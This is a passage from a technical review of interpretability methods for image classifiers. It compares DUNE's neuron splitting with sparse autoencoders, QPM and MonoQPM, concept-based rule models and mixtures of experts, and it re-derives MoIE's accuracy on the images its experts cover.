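4. It creates one subunit per cluster and divides the neuron's weights among them. If an input matters much more for one cluster than for the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If several clusters stand out together, their subunits share it equally, and if none do, all subunits share it.
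5. It adds the subunits' values to recover the neuron's original value.

A margin ρ between 0 and 1 defines "much more" in step 4. A cluster wins an input outright if ρ times its score for that input is higher than every other cluster's. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most selectively to its own cluster.

The sum in step 5 is exact for any image. Let wⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾ be the part of weight Wⱼ that subunit c receives, and b⁽ᶜ⁾ its part of the neuron's constant b. The parts add up to the whole, so

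Σ_c (Σⱼ wⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾qⱼ + b⁽ᶜ⁾) = Σⱼ (Σ_c wⱼ⁽ᶜ⁾) qⱼ + Σ_c b⁽ᶜ⁾

= Σⱼ Wⱼqⱼ + b,

which is the neuron's original value.

An invented neuron has three inputs, with weights of 2, 3 and 1, and a constant of −1. The first input is active for dogs, the second for violins and the third for anything brown. A photograph of a dog gives the inputs 2, 0 and 1, and one of a violin gives 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying by the weights gives contributions of (4, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 3, 1) for the violin, which become (0.97, 0, 0.24) and (0, 0.95, 0.32) after rescaling. If ρ is 0.5, the dog subunit gets all of the first weight and the violin subunit all of the second. They share the third because 0.24 is more than half of 0.32. The table also includes an arbitrary division of the same neuron into subunits A and B.

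| | Weights | Constant | Dog | Violin | Dog and violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2, 3, 1 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Dog subunit | 2, 0, 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Violin subunit | 0, 3, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Arbitrary subunit A | 2, 3, 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Arbitrary subunit B | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The dog and violin subunits add up to the original value in every column, and each responds to only one of the two objects. Subunits A and B also add up to the original value, but A responds to both dogs and violins, as the original neuron does.

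The proof works only where the neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs and the network adds the subunits before applying the next nonlinear function. If two subunits have values of 3 and −2, their sum is 1, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves it at 1. Applying that function to each subunit before adding them would give 3. DUNE therefore covers linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, the simplest kind, and Bağcı and colleagues leave attention heads to future work.

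### The accuracy that sparse autoencoders lose

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several SAEs. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained without labels, and split the 768 neurons of its last layer into about 6,100 subunits. The SAEs had about the same number of directions. For each method, they replaced the layer's output with the rebuilt version and measured accuracy on ImageNet. They also report R², the share of the variation in the original values that the rebuilt values reproduce, along with three measures of interpretability:

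- Coherence is the average similarity, in the encoder's own representation, between the 100 images that activate a unit most.
- Predictability is the correlation between a unit's values on new images and the values predicted from a single concept.
- The win rate comes from comparisons between pairs of methods. Three vision-language models look at the nine images that most activate a unit from each method and vote on which set is more coherent.

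| Method | Accuracy | R² | Coherence | Predictability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 84.3% | 100% | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% |
| DUNE | 84.29% | 100% | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 84.27% | 99.97% | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 82.86% | 90.3% | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% |
| TopK SAE | 82.19% | 88.6% | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47% |
| Archetypal SAE | 81.26% | 84.8% | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% |
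| Partly non-negative factorisation | 78.28% | 57.2% | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% |
| Basic SAE | 77.63% | 47.8% | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35% |

The difference between 84.29% and 84.3% is due only to rounding. The SAEs with fairly interpretable directions lost 1.4 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the basic SAE lost 6.7. DUNE had the highest coherence and predictability without losing any accuracy, although the judges preferred the factorisation.

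However, how much accuracy an SAE loses depends on the encoder. When Bağcı and colleagues repeated the comparison on a vision transformer trained with labels, every SAE stayed within about 0.2 points of the original 85.1% accuracy, even one that reproduced only 80% of the variation. On ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, the largest loss was 0.08 points. These classifiers probably make little use of the information the SAEs leave out. The case for an exact method is therefore stronger for general-purpose encoders like DINOv2 than for networks already trained to tell the classes apart. Even where accuracy is equal, though, an SAE may change the prediction for some images, which an exact split can't do.

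### Why preserving the output is not enough

The JumpReLU SAE kept almost all the accuracy, but it scored below the original neurons on all three measures of interpretability. An SAE can rebuild an embedding closely without separating any concepts. This one had 6,100 directions for 768 neurons, so it could use one direction for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. These 1,536 directions would copy the embedding perfectly but be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

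The JumpReLU SAE's directions also changed almost completely between training runs. When Bağcı and colleagues repeated Fel and colleagues' comparison of SAEs trained from different seeds, the JumpReLU SAE's average cosine similarity was 0.13, about what unrelated random directions would score in 768 dimensions. DUNE scored 0.92, but it has no random starting point, so its repeated runs only test how stable the clustering is.

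Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. They prove that accurate reconstruction, few active directions and one concept per direction compete with each other. In their simplified model, every concept has its own direction, at right angles to the others. An SAE that never mixes concepts then satisfies

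reconstruction error + average number of active directions = average number of concepts present.

Suppose every image contains a beak, feathers and a branch, and the SAE may use only two directions per image. If each direction represents one concept, the SAE leaves one out, and its error is 1. If one direction represents "beak and feathers" and the other "branch", the error is 0, but the first direction is polysemantic. Mixing concepts therefore reduces an SAE's error when the concepts often appear together, whereas neurons tend to combine concepts that rarely appear together. An SAE with almost no error, such as the JumpReLU SAE, probably activates many directions at once, mixes concepts, or does both.

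An exact method can fail in the same way. DUNE's unchanged accuracy is no evidence that its subunits mean anything, because the proof never uses the clusters. Any division of the weights preserves the output, as subunits A and B did. When Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's weights into random groups, the resulting subunits had a coherence of 35.7 and a predictability of 13.4, close to the original neurons' 36.2 and 10.5. Principal component analysis, which describes the embedding along a new set of axes, also preserves the embedding exactly if it keeps all 768 axes. Its components were even less interpretable than the neurons, with a coherence of 23.4 and a predictability of 9.1.

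### Do the subunits correspond to concepts?

The random division is a good control because it also preserves the output and has a similar number of subunits. DUNE's coherence is almost twice as high as the random division's, and its predictability is two and a half times as high, so the clusters must capture some real structure in the network.

The individual measures are less reliable. Coherence favours methods that work in the encoder's own representation. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered the embeddings directly and used the cluster centres as directions, coherence rose to 80.1, compared with 64.9 for DUNE. But predictability fell to 25.7, and the three judges preferred DUNE's subunits. Mencattini and colleagues checked widely used interpretability measures on SAEs for language models. They derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity must meet, and no measure clearly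 met them. Computation-heavy measures that rely on a language model did worse than much simpler ones. It is therefore reassuring that DUNE beats the random division on several different measures.

DUNE leaves each network's output unchanged, but its subunits aren't always easier to interpret than an SAE's directions. On the transformer trained with labels, DUNE had the highest coherence and a win rate of 79%. On ConvNeXtV2, however, its predictability was 18.5, barely above the original neurons' 18.2 and far below the best SAE's 33.0. On DINOv2, with half as many subunits, its predictability was 28.6, compared with 40.4 for the Archetypal SAE.

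Changing the subunits and observing the result is a more direct test. Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. For example, they gave it a photograph with a cake, asked it whether there was a cake, and calculated how strongly each subunit pushed it towards "yes". They then set the most influential subunits to zero and asked for a new description. They did this for 2,955 image-object pairs.

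Zeroing the subunits responsible for 80% of the push towards "yes" removed the object from 54% of the descriptions. The new descriptions still mentioned 67% of the other objects. The same procedure on the original neurons removed the object from only 15% of the descriptions and kept 79% of the other objects. The subunits give much better control over a single object than the neurons, but with considerable side effects.

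### From six thousand subunits to a short list

DUNE doesn't produce a short list of concepts for an image. The SAEs in the comparison typically have a target of about 20 active directions per patch, but nearly all of DUNE's subunits have a non-zero value for every patch, and some values are negative. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the subunits harder to interpret. They also point out that several neurons may each have a subunit for the same concept, because DUNE splits every neuron separately. Removing the duplicates would shorten the list, but the output would no longer exactly match the original network's.

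A user could instead read only the ten subunits that most influence the prediction, but those ten don't add up to the original value. Suppose four subunits contribute 5, 4, −3 and −4 to the score for "warbler". The total is 2, which is weak support, but the two largest positive contributions add up to 9, which suggests strong support. Any short list is therefore an approximation again, and someone has to test how well it reproduces the prediction.

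The experiment with the descriptions suggests that such a list would have to be long. Zeroing the subunits responsible for the first 20% of the push removed the object from only 11% of the descriptions. When Bağcı and colleagues used the same 20% share for the Matching Pursuit SAE, but gave its directions negative values instead of zero, the object disappeared from 53% of the descriptions and 60% of the other objects remained. DUNE's subunits for that share had to be set twice as far below zero, relative to their maximum, to remove the object from 60% of the descriptions, and only 44% of the other objects remained. So the SAE seems to represent an object with a more compact group of directions.

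DUNE also explains only one layer at a time. A transformer such as DINOv2 adds each layer's output to a running total, and the subunits of the last layer don't describe what the earlier layers added. Splitting the layer takes 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the resulting network runs about 17% more slowly.

### Splitting the features of an interpretable model

Another way to get a short list is to start with a model that already has one and split its polysemantic features. *QPM* (2025) introduces such a model, in which each class's score is the plain sum of just five features. To build it, the researchers train an ordinary network with an extra penalty that encourages its features to differ. They then solve an optimisation problem called a quadratic program, which selects a small set of features and assigns them to classes. Finally, they retrain the network with these assignments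 fixed. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adapts the method to frozen general-purpose encoders.

Because there are few features, many classes share each one, about 100 classes per feature on ImageNet. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that these features are often polysemantic and splits them without retraining the network. For each feature, the method takes the correctly classified training images from the classes that use the feature and records which parts of the earlier layers are active. It compresses this record to one number per image and clusters these values, using a statistical criterion to decide how many clusters to form. The average feature splits into 2.6 concepts on the CUB birds and 4.9 on ImageNet. For example, one bird feature splits into a concept for gulls and other white seabirds and another for sparrows.

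To classify a new image, MonoQPM starts from the original model's class scores. For each feature, it finds the highest-scoring class that uses it and keeps only the concepts that belong to that class. It sets the feature's other concepts to the value they have when there is no evidence for them. If the model predicts a gull, the gull class keeps its full score, while the sparrow classes lose the support they got only because they share a feature with gulls. The top prediction therefore stays the same.

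The lower scores for unlikely classes are useful when the model returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. Conformal prediction can guarantee that such a set contains the correct class at a chosen rate, such as 88% of the time. The version that Norrenbrock and colleagues focus on adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold. If many unlikely classes have slightly inflated scores, it takes more classes to reach the threshold. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's at the 88% rate.

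Smaller sets don't prove that the concepts are right, however. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried a simpler method that groups similar classes without checking what the feature responds to in any image. It reduced a measure of the average set size on CUB from 2.75 to 2.00, while MonoQPM reduced it to 1.97. Better evidence comes from a dataset that mixes bird species with car models. On three convolutional networks, MonoQPM never put a bird and a car in the same concept, although it had no information about which collection each image came from. Its results were weaker on a transformer, where one of the two kinds of prediction set became slightly larger and the class probabilities became less accurate.

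MonoQPM's predictions match those of QPM, which is less accurate than an ordinary network. *QPM* reports a smaller accuracy gap than earlier models of this kind had. On ImageNet, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct class is 1.35 for QPM and 0.96 for the network it was built from.

The explanations also aren't instance-specific. MonoQPM infers which concepts are present from the class scores, so every photograph classified as a gull, including a misclassified sparrow, gets the same list of gull concepts, and only their strengths vary.

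## Training the interpretable model directly

QPM builds an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box. Some researchers think this is the only acceptable approach for high-stakes decisions such as parole or medical treatment. If they are right, it matters less how much accuracy a black box loses when it is converted into an interpretable model, because nobody needs the black box.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

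In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a black box with a second, simpler model, because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, it could replace the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users who don't know which ones those are can't trust any of them.

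Even if the second model's predictions closely match the first's, its explanations may be wrong, because it may use different features. Suppose a program uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has seen, so a second model could imitate the program fairly well using race. Its explanation would then be "because this person is black", even though the program doesn't use race.

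This objection applies to MoIE or AnyBottle when someone uses them to explain the original black box. If someone replaces the black box with them, their concept weights or rules are part of the actual computation, so a disagreement with the black box is no longer an error in the explanation. DUNE matches the black box perfectly, but only because it keeps the whole computation, which is as complicated as before.

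Rudin also calls it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate. Her strongest evidence comes from data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of previous arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. In criminal justice, three if-then rules were as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with more than 130 factors.

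Pixels have no such meaning, so images are a harder case. For these, Rudin relies on prototype networks, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from, though harder to train. However, they show only which throats are similar, not which property makes them so.

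Rudin's theoretical argument is that limited data often allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes an interpretable model. The medical networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained fit the premise, since equally accurate copies gave different outputs for many images. But those copies were all deep networks, and Rudin says only that an interpretable alternative is likely to exist, not that this is proven. Finding one can also take considerable computation and expert knowledge.

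### A new rule for every image

In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) let a concept bottleneck model's rule change with the image. Their Deep Concept Reasoner represents each concept by a truth value between 0 and 1 and by an embedding, a vector that can hold more information. For each class, one neural network uses the embedding to determine whether the concept is relevant, and another determines whether the rule requires the concept to be present or absent. The model then evaluates the rule using only the truth values.

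For example, the rule for a banana might be "yellow AND NOT round", which ignores softness. If an image scores 0.8 for "yellow" and 0.1 for "round", then "NOT round" scores 0.9. The model takes the lowest value in the rule, so the score for "banana" is 0.8.

The rule shows how the truth values lead to the prediction, but not why the image received that rule. For an unripe banana, the networks could produce "NOT yellow AND NOT round". More generally, they could recognise the class from the embeddings and then produce whichever rule happens to be true. One experiment suggests that the embeddings matter a great deal. Barbiero and colleagues trained models on one set of facial attributes and tested them on a partly different set. Interpretable models that used only truth values did little better than chance, but the Deep Concept Reasoner still worked well. Barbiero and colleagues attribute this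 to the additional information in the embeddings.

There are too many possible rules to read in advance. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each concept, so 112 bird concepts allow 3¹¹² rules per species, or more than 10⁵³. To give an overview, the researchers collect the rules for all training images and join them with OR. They acknowledge that this summary may not match the model's exact reasoning. A new image can receive a rule that isn't in the collection. The summary also accepts an image if any collected rule fits, whereas the model evaluates only the rule it produced for that image.

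### Choosing from a fixed rulebook

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, limit the number of rules so that a person can inspect them all. Their Concept-based Memory Reasoner learns a rulebook for each class, with at most three rules per species in the bird experiment. A neural network, the selector, assigns each rule a probability based on the image. The model evaluates the rules on the predicted concepts and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities.

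Users can read the whole rulebook before deployment, change a rule or add their own. A program can also prove properties that hold whichever rule the selector picks. In a model for celebrity faces, every rule for "wavy hair" that could be true included "NOT bald", so the model can't predict wavy hair for a face it recognises as bald. It can still predict wavy hair for a bald person if it fails to recognise the baldness, because the proof covers only the logic.

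But a readable rulebook doesn't prevent the selector from making the decision itself. Debot and colleagues prove that their model can match any neural network that answers a yes-or-no question, whatever the concepts are. The proof uses three rules:

- An empty rule, which is always true.
- A rule that requires every concept to be present.
- A rule that requires every concept to be absent.

The selector picks the empty rule to predict the class. To reject the class, it picks a false rule from the other two, at least one of which is false for any image. The prediction then depends entirely on the selector.

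Debot and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an incomplete concept list no longer limits accuracy. They also recognise the danger and add a training term that favours rules resembling the concepts in the images they apply to. The term doesn't always work. With a single concept for the faces, the model learned an empty rule and two rules that together could reject any image. Even with 12 concepts, three of its rules could never be true because they required a person to be both bald and blond.

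On the face images, the model predicted all three attributes correctly for 63.2% of images, close to the black box's 65.3%. The bird test is less informative because it used only ten species and the black box reached an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the model and 0.50 for guessing. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the idea by also learning a finite set of rules for each concept.

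### Linear and symbolic experts

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, keep the fixed stock but allow other formulas than Boolean rules. Their model has three parts:

- The concept encoder predicts the concepts c from the image x.
- The selector assigns a probability to each of M experts, also from the image.
- Expert m uses a fixed set of formulas, tₘ, to calculate the class scores from the concepts.

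If y is the class, the parts combine as

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x) Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | c, tₘ).

For a new image, the model draws one expert according to the selector's probabilities and uses only that expert's formulas. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues with MoIE, De Santis and colleagues train all the experts together on the true classes and give the selector the image's full embedding. Their model needs no residual, so its coverage is 100%.

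A linear expert adds up weighted concepts and a constant. One formula for squirrels adds about 4.5 if the animal is grey and 1.9 if it has paws, but subtracts 5.6 if it is hairless and 8.4 if it is black.

To give a symbolic expert a more complicated formula, De Santis and colleagues first train a small neural network in its place. They then use an evolutionary search to look for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs using only operations the user has approved. Finally, they replace the network with the formula and adjust its constants. For pictures of a pendulum, they defined the horizontal position as 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle, and the search recovered this formula almost exactly.

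LICEM calculates new linear weights for every image, and its weight of brown underparts for the crested auklet varied continuously around zero. With a fixed stock of two linear experts, that weight had only two possible values, which a person can check. There are still many weights to check, because even with one expert for the 200 bird species, training left 22,353 of the 22,400 possible weights in use.

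### How many experts are enough?

De Santis and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error for a smooth function f of n concepts, each with values between a and b:

maximum error ≤ C · (b − a)ᵏ⁺¹ / M^((k+1)/n) · ‖f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾‖.

Here C is a constant and k is the highest degree of the experts' formulas, which is 1 for linear experts. The last factor measures the size of the function's derivatives of order k + 1. For linear experts, this is roughly how strongly the function curves, so a nearly linear function needs fewer experts than a more curved one.

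The number of concepts makes a large difference. With linear experts, halving the limit takes 2^(n/2) times as many of them:

| Number of concepts | Increase in experts needed to halve the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 10 | 32 times |
| 22 | 2,048 times |
| 112 | about 7 × 10¹⁶ times |

So the formula gives no practical guidance for a long list of bird attributes. It also assumes that the concepts determine the correct answer, which isn't true of an incomplete list.

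### Results for birds and animals

The black box in these experiments is a small neural network that takes frozen DINOv2 embeddings as input, and the concept models use the same embeddings. De Santis and colleagues tested each model with the usual concept list and with a much shorter one. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
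|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 81.7 | 81.3 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| One linear expert | 68.6 | 54.6 | 97.6 | 74.2 |
| Two linear experts | 70.0 | 68.4 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| Five linear experts | 70.5 | 69.1 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Five symbolic experts | 69.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| One neural network on the concepts | 70.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 | 74.5 |
| Memory Reasoner, five rules per class | 0.4 | 60.6 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
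| Deep Concept Reasoner | 19.8 | 61.5 | 26.0 | 96.6 |

With the complete list of animal attributes, one linear expert matches the black box. For the birds, even five linear experts are 11.2 points less accurate than the black box. Errors in the predicted concepts are a more likely cause than the experts' simple formulas, since an unrestricted neural network on the same concepts does no better. About 95% of the concept predictions are correct, so an average photograph has around five errors among its 112 concepts. The experts were trained on the true concept labels, which don't contain these errors.

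The results for nine animal concepts are more surprising. A neural network that sees only these concepts reaches 74.5%, which is probably close to the highest accuracy they allow, but two linear experts reach 97.3%. The extra accuracy must depend on the selector, because it is the only other part of the model with access to the image. If two animals have the same nine concepts, a single linear expert always ranks them in the same order, but two experts can rank them in opposite orders, and the selector then determines the answer.

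De Santis and colleagues describe this as several experts compensating for incomplete concepts. As with MoIE, a user can't see why the selector chose a particular expert, a limitation they acknowledge. When the concepts can't separate two animals, the prediction depends on that hidden reason. Debot and Marra have proposed a score for how strongly a model depends on such a sidechannel.

The bird results are consistent with this. When De Santis and colleagues used neural networks as the five experts, accuracy was 74.7% with all 112 concepts and 77.2% with 22 of them. The shorter list can't contain more information about the species. Having fewer concepts to get wrong may explain part of the difference, but the shorter list also leaves more for the selector to do.

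Explanations may also vary less between images than the number of experts suggests. Five linear experts have 250 formulas for the 50 animals, but the model sizes that De Santis and colleagues report correspond to about 56 formulas with the complete concept list and 68 with the short one. If these are the formulas the model used on the test images, most animals had only one formula, with the same weights for every photograph.

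### Why long Boolean rules fail

With all 112 bird concepts, the Memory Reasoner is no better than guessing among 200 species. On CIFAR-10, with 143 concepts and ten classes, its accuracy is between 8.9% and 13.6%, depending on the number of rules. The Deep Concept Reasoner fails with fewer concepts, reaching only 26.0% accuracy with the 85 animal concepts. Several researchers worked on all three methods, which makes an unfair comparison less likely.

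De Santis and colleagues blame the use of AND in the rules, because one wrong concept makes the whole rule false. If each of 112 concepts were right 95.1% of the time and the errors were independent, all 112 would be right for only 0.4% of images. In a linear formula, a wrong concept changes the score only by its own weight.

Real rules can do better than this calculation suggests, because they may ignore some concepts and errors tend to occur together. For the 85 animal concepts, which are 99.5% accurate, the same calculation gives about 68%, but the Memory Reasoner reaches 96.5%. The researchers also tested the explanation directly by training models on random subsets of the bird and CIFAR-10 concept lists. As the subsets grew, the Boolean models became less accurate and the linear ones more accurate.

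A Memory Reasoner can provably match any neural network, so suitable rules and a suitable selector exist even for the birds. Training didn't find them, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The case for converting an existing network

Those who convert trained networks can reply that strong pretrained models already exist and are in use. Experiments with directly trained models support this reply, because most of the image models also start from a pretrained network. De Santis and colleagues use DINOv2 for bird and animal images, Debot and colleagues use a pretrained ResNet-18 for birds and faces, and Rudin's prototype networks add a layer to an existing classifier. "Training directly" here mostly means training an interpretable final part on an uninterpreted encoder, much as a post-hoc CBM does. Unlike in MoIE or AnyBottle, the final part learns from the true classes without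 an existing classifier to guide it.

That difference matters if a hospital already relies on a classifier and wants to know how it reaches its diagnoses. Training a new model, however accurate, doesn't explain how the existing one works. Rudin would rather have the hospital replace the classifier. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of her proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

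If the ban applied to the classifiers in these experiments, it would rule out the black box for the animals, where one linear expert is just as accurate, but allow it for the birds, where the best linear model is 11 points less accurate. In both cases, the encoder that supplies the embeddings would remain uninterpreted.

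## Which images keep their accuracy, and whether it is still the same model

A ban like the one Rudin suggests requires a reliable figure for how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their mixture of interpretable experts (MoIE) doesn't compromise the black box's performance. But the experts leave some images to an uninterpreted residual, so the size of the loss depends on which images one counts.

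### MoIE's results on seven tasks

The first table shows percentage accuracy on the bird (CUB) and animal (AwA2) datasets. Figures for the concept models are averages over five random seeds. One of the baselines, a concept embedding model, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score.

| Model | Birds, ResNet-101 | Birds, ViT | Animals, ResNet-101 | Animals, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
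| Black box | 88 | 92 | 89 | 99 |
| Concept embedding model | 77 | – | 88 | – |
| Sequential CBM | 65 | 86 | 88 | 94 |
| Sequential CBM with logic network | 71 | 88 | 86 | 93 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 76 | 85 | 82 | 94 |
| Post-hoc CBM with logic network | 80 | 89 | 85 | 96 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 85 | 91 | 87 | 98 |
| Hybrid with logic network | 85 | 91 | 88 | 98 |
| MoIE, experts only (coverage) | 86 (90) | 91 (95) | 87 (91) | 97 (94) |
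| MoIE with final residual | 84 | 90 | 86 | 94 |

The medical results are AUROC values, which can't be compared with accuracies. Three baselines need concept labels that the skin-lesion collections lack.

| Model | HAM10000 | SIIM-ISIC | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Concept embedding model | – | – | 0.76 |
| Sequential CBM, with or without logic network | – | – | 0.79 |
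| Post-hoc CBM | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc CBM with logic network | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Hybrid with logic network | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| MoIE, experts only (coverage) | 0.95 (90%) | 0.84 (94%) | 0.87 (98%) |
| MoIE with final residual | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The experts alone stay within two percentage points of the black box's accuracy on birds and animals. When the residual is added so that the model classifies every image, the gap grows to between two and five points.

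The accuracies in the "experts only" row must be for the covered images alone. If they were the share of all images classified correctly, adding the residual could only raise them, but it lowers them in all four columns.

The effusion result is worse than in the group's later chest x-ray paper, where the experts scored 0.93 on 90% of the images and the black box scored 0.92. The higher coverage here can't be the only reason, because the score with the residual is also lower (0.86 compared with 0.91).

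### Comparing the models on the same images

The selectors send an image to an expert when that expert can imitate the black box well on it. The images the experts cover are therefore likely to be easier than average for the black box too. Comparing the experts' accuracy on these images with the black box's accuracy on all images favours the experts.

The published figures allow a fairer estimate. Take 1,000 bird photographs and the ResNet-101 black box:

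- The experts handle 900 photographs and get 86% of them right, which is 774.
- With the residual, the total is 840, so the residual gets 66 of its 100 photographs right.
- The black box gets 880 right in total. If it also gets 66 of those 100 right, it gets 814 of the other 900 right, or 90.4%.

On the photographs that the experts handle, the gap is then 4.4 points instead of 2. The same calculation gives the following results for the other columns. The brackets show how much each figure could vary because the published accuracies and coverages are rounded to whole percentages.

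| | Birds, ResNet-101 | Birds, ViT | Animals, ResNet-101 | Animals, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published gap, experts only (points) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Residual's accuracy on uncovered images | 66% (55–76) | 71% (47–91) | 76% (64–87) | 47% (25–66) |
| Black box on covered images, if it equals the residual elsewhere | 90.4% | 93.1% | 90.3% | Impossible |
| Gap on covered images (points) | 4.4 (3.3–5.6) | 2.1 (1.0–3.2) | 3.3 (2.2–4.4) | 1.9 to 3.0 |

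The first three gaps depend on the assumption that the black box does as badly as the residual on the uncovered images. If it does better there, more of its errors fall on the covered images and the gap on those shrinks. In the extreme case, the ResNet-101 black box would get all 100 uncovered photographs right and 780 of the 900 covered ones, or 86.7%. That is still slightly above the experts' 86%, but the difference could be due to rounding. Ghosh and colleagues could settle this by reporting the black box's accuracy on the covered images.

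AUROC doesn't split up so easily because it compares pairs of images, one benign and one malignant. Suppose the experts cover 90% of the benign and 90% of the malignant lesions in HAM10000. They then cover both lesions in 81% of the pairs. If the AUROC is 0.95 on those pairs and 0.92 on all pairs, it is roughly 0.79 on the rest, most of which combine a covered lesion with an uncovered one. It may be lower there because the two scores in such a pair come from different models. If the residual ranked its own lesions correctly but scored them all too high, it would still lower the overall AUROC.

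### Where the residual is worse than the black box

For the animals with the ViT, the assumption that the residual and the black box are equally accurate on uncovered images can't be true. Out of 1,000 photographs, the black box gets ten wrong and the experts leave 60 uncovered. Even if all ten errors are among those 60, the black box gets 50 of them right, or 83%, while the residual gets about 28 right, or 47%. With the rounding most favourable to the assumption, the black box would still be at least 11 points more accurate on these images.

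This conflicts with part of the paper's account of hard images. Ghosh and colleagues ran the original black box on the images left over in each round and plotted its accuracy next to the residual's. They found that the black box also classifies these images poorly and concluded that the images are hard in themselves. For the birds with ResNet-101, an accuracy of 66% for both models would fit that conclusion. For the animals with the ViT, the leftover images may well be harder than average, but the original black box correctly classifies most of the images that the residual gets wrong.

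Repeatedly subtracting the experts' scores may explain this, since it can change which class ranks highest. Ghosh and colleagues set their 70% limit for the residual because a weaker network isn't reliable enough to distil from. In two of the four columns, the implied accuracy is below that limit, yet the residual still classifies every image the experts leave over.

The model could avoid much of the accuracy loss by sending the uncovered animal images to the original black box instead of the final residual. Its overall accuracy would then be between 96% and 97% rather than 94%. The explanations would stay the same, because the uncovered images have none in either case.

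The accuracy seems to fall gradually. For the ViT on bird images, the first expert and its residual together reach about 92%, the same as the black box. After six rounds, the overall accuracy is 90%. Stopping earlier would probably preserve more accuracy, but fewer images would get an explanation.

### Why the residual doesn't correct the experts

The hybrid post-hoc CBM is at least as accurate as MoIE with its residual on six of the seven tasks. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this advantage to the different purposes of the two residuals. The hybrid fits its residual on the complete dataset, so the residual can correct the concept model's mistakes on any image. For MoIE, Ghosh and colleagues assume that a black box has an interpretable part, which they want the experts to reproduce, and an uninterpretable part, which they leave to the residual. MoIE's residual therefore handles only the hardest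 images and never changes an expert's answer.

This is a reasonable choice for explanation because the hybrid's residual contributes to every prediction. A doctor who wants some predictions fully explained could accept a small loss of accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the hybrid as only slightly better, which is true for most of the tasks. The gap is larger for the animals with the ViT, where the hybrid gets 2% of the images wrong and MoIE with its residual gets 6% wrong. On SIIM-ISIC, MoIE scores higher than the hybrid, 0.82 to 0.79, but the hybrid's standard error of 0.056 is larger than the difference.

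### Letting a single model decline images too

Unequal coverage also affects the comparison with simpler concept models. On the bird photographs with ResNet-101, the experts reach 86% and the post-hoc CBM with one logic network reaches 80%. The single network must classify every photograph, whereas the hardest tenth can go to the residual instead of the experts.

If the single network could also decline a tenth of the photographs, it would reach 86% accuracy on the rest only if its accuracy on the declined ones were as low as 26%. The corresponding figures are about 51% for the birds with the ViT, 65% for the animals with ResNet-101 and 80% for the animals with the ViT. Classifiers tend to be less accurate where they are less confident, so a single network that declined its least confident predictions might well match the experts on the animals with either network, and perhaps on the birds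 with the ViT.

The experts' advantage for the birds with ResNet-101 looks more secure, since 26% is a low accuracy even for difficult photographs. A direct test would compare all the models at the same coverage, measuring each one's accuracy on the images it keeps. MoIE's varied explanations would still be an advantage if the accuracies were equal.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

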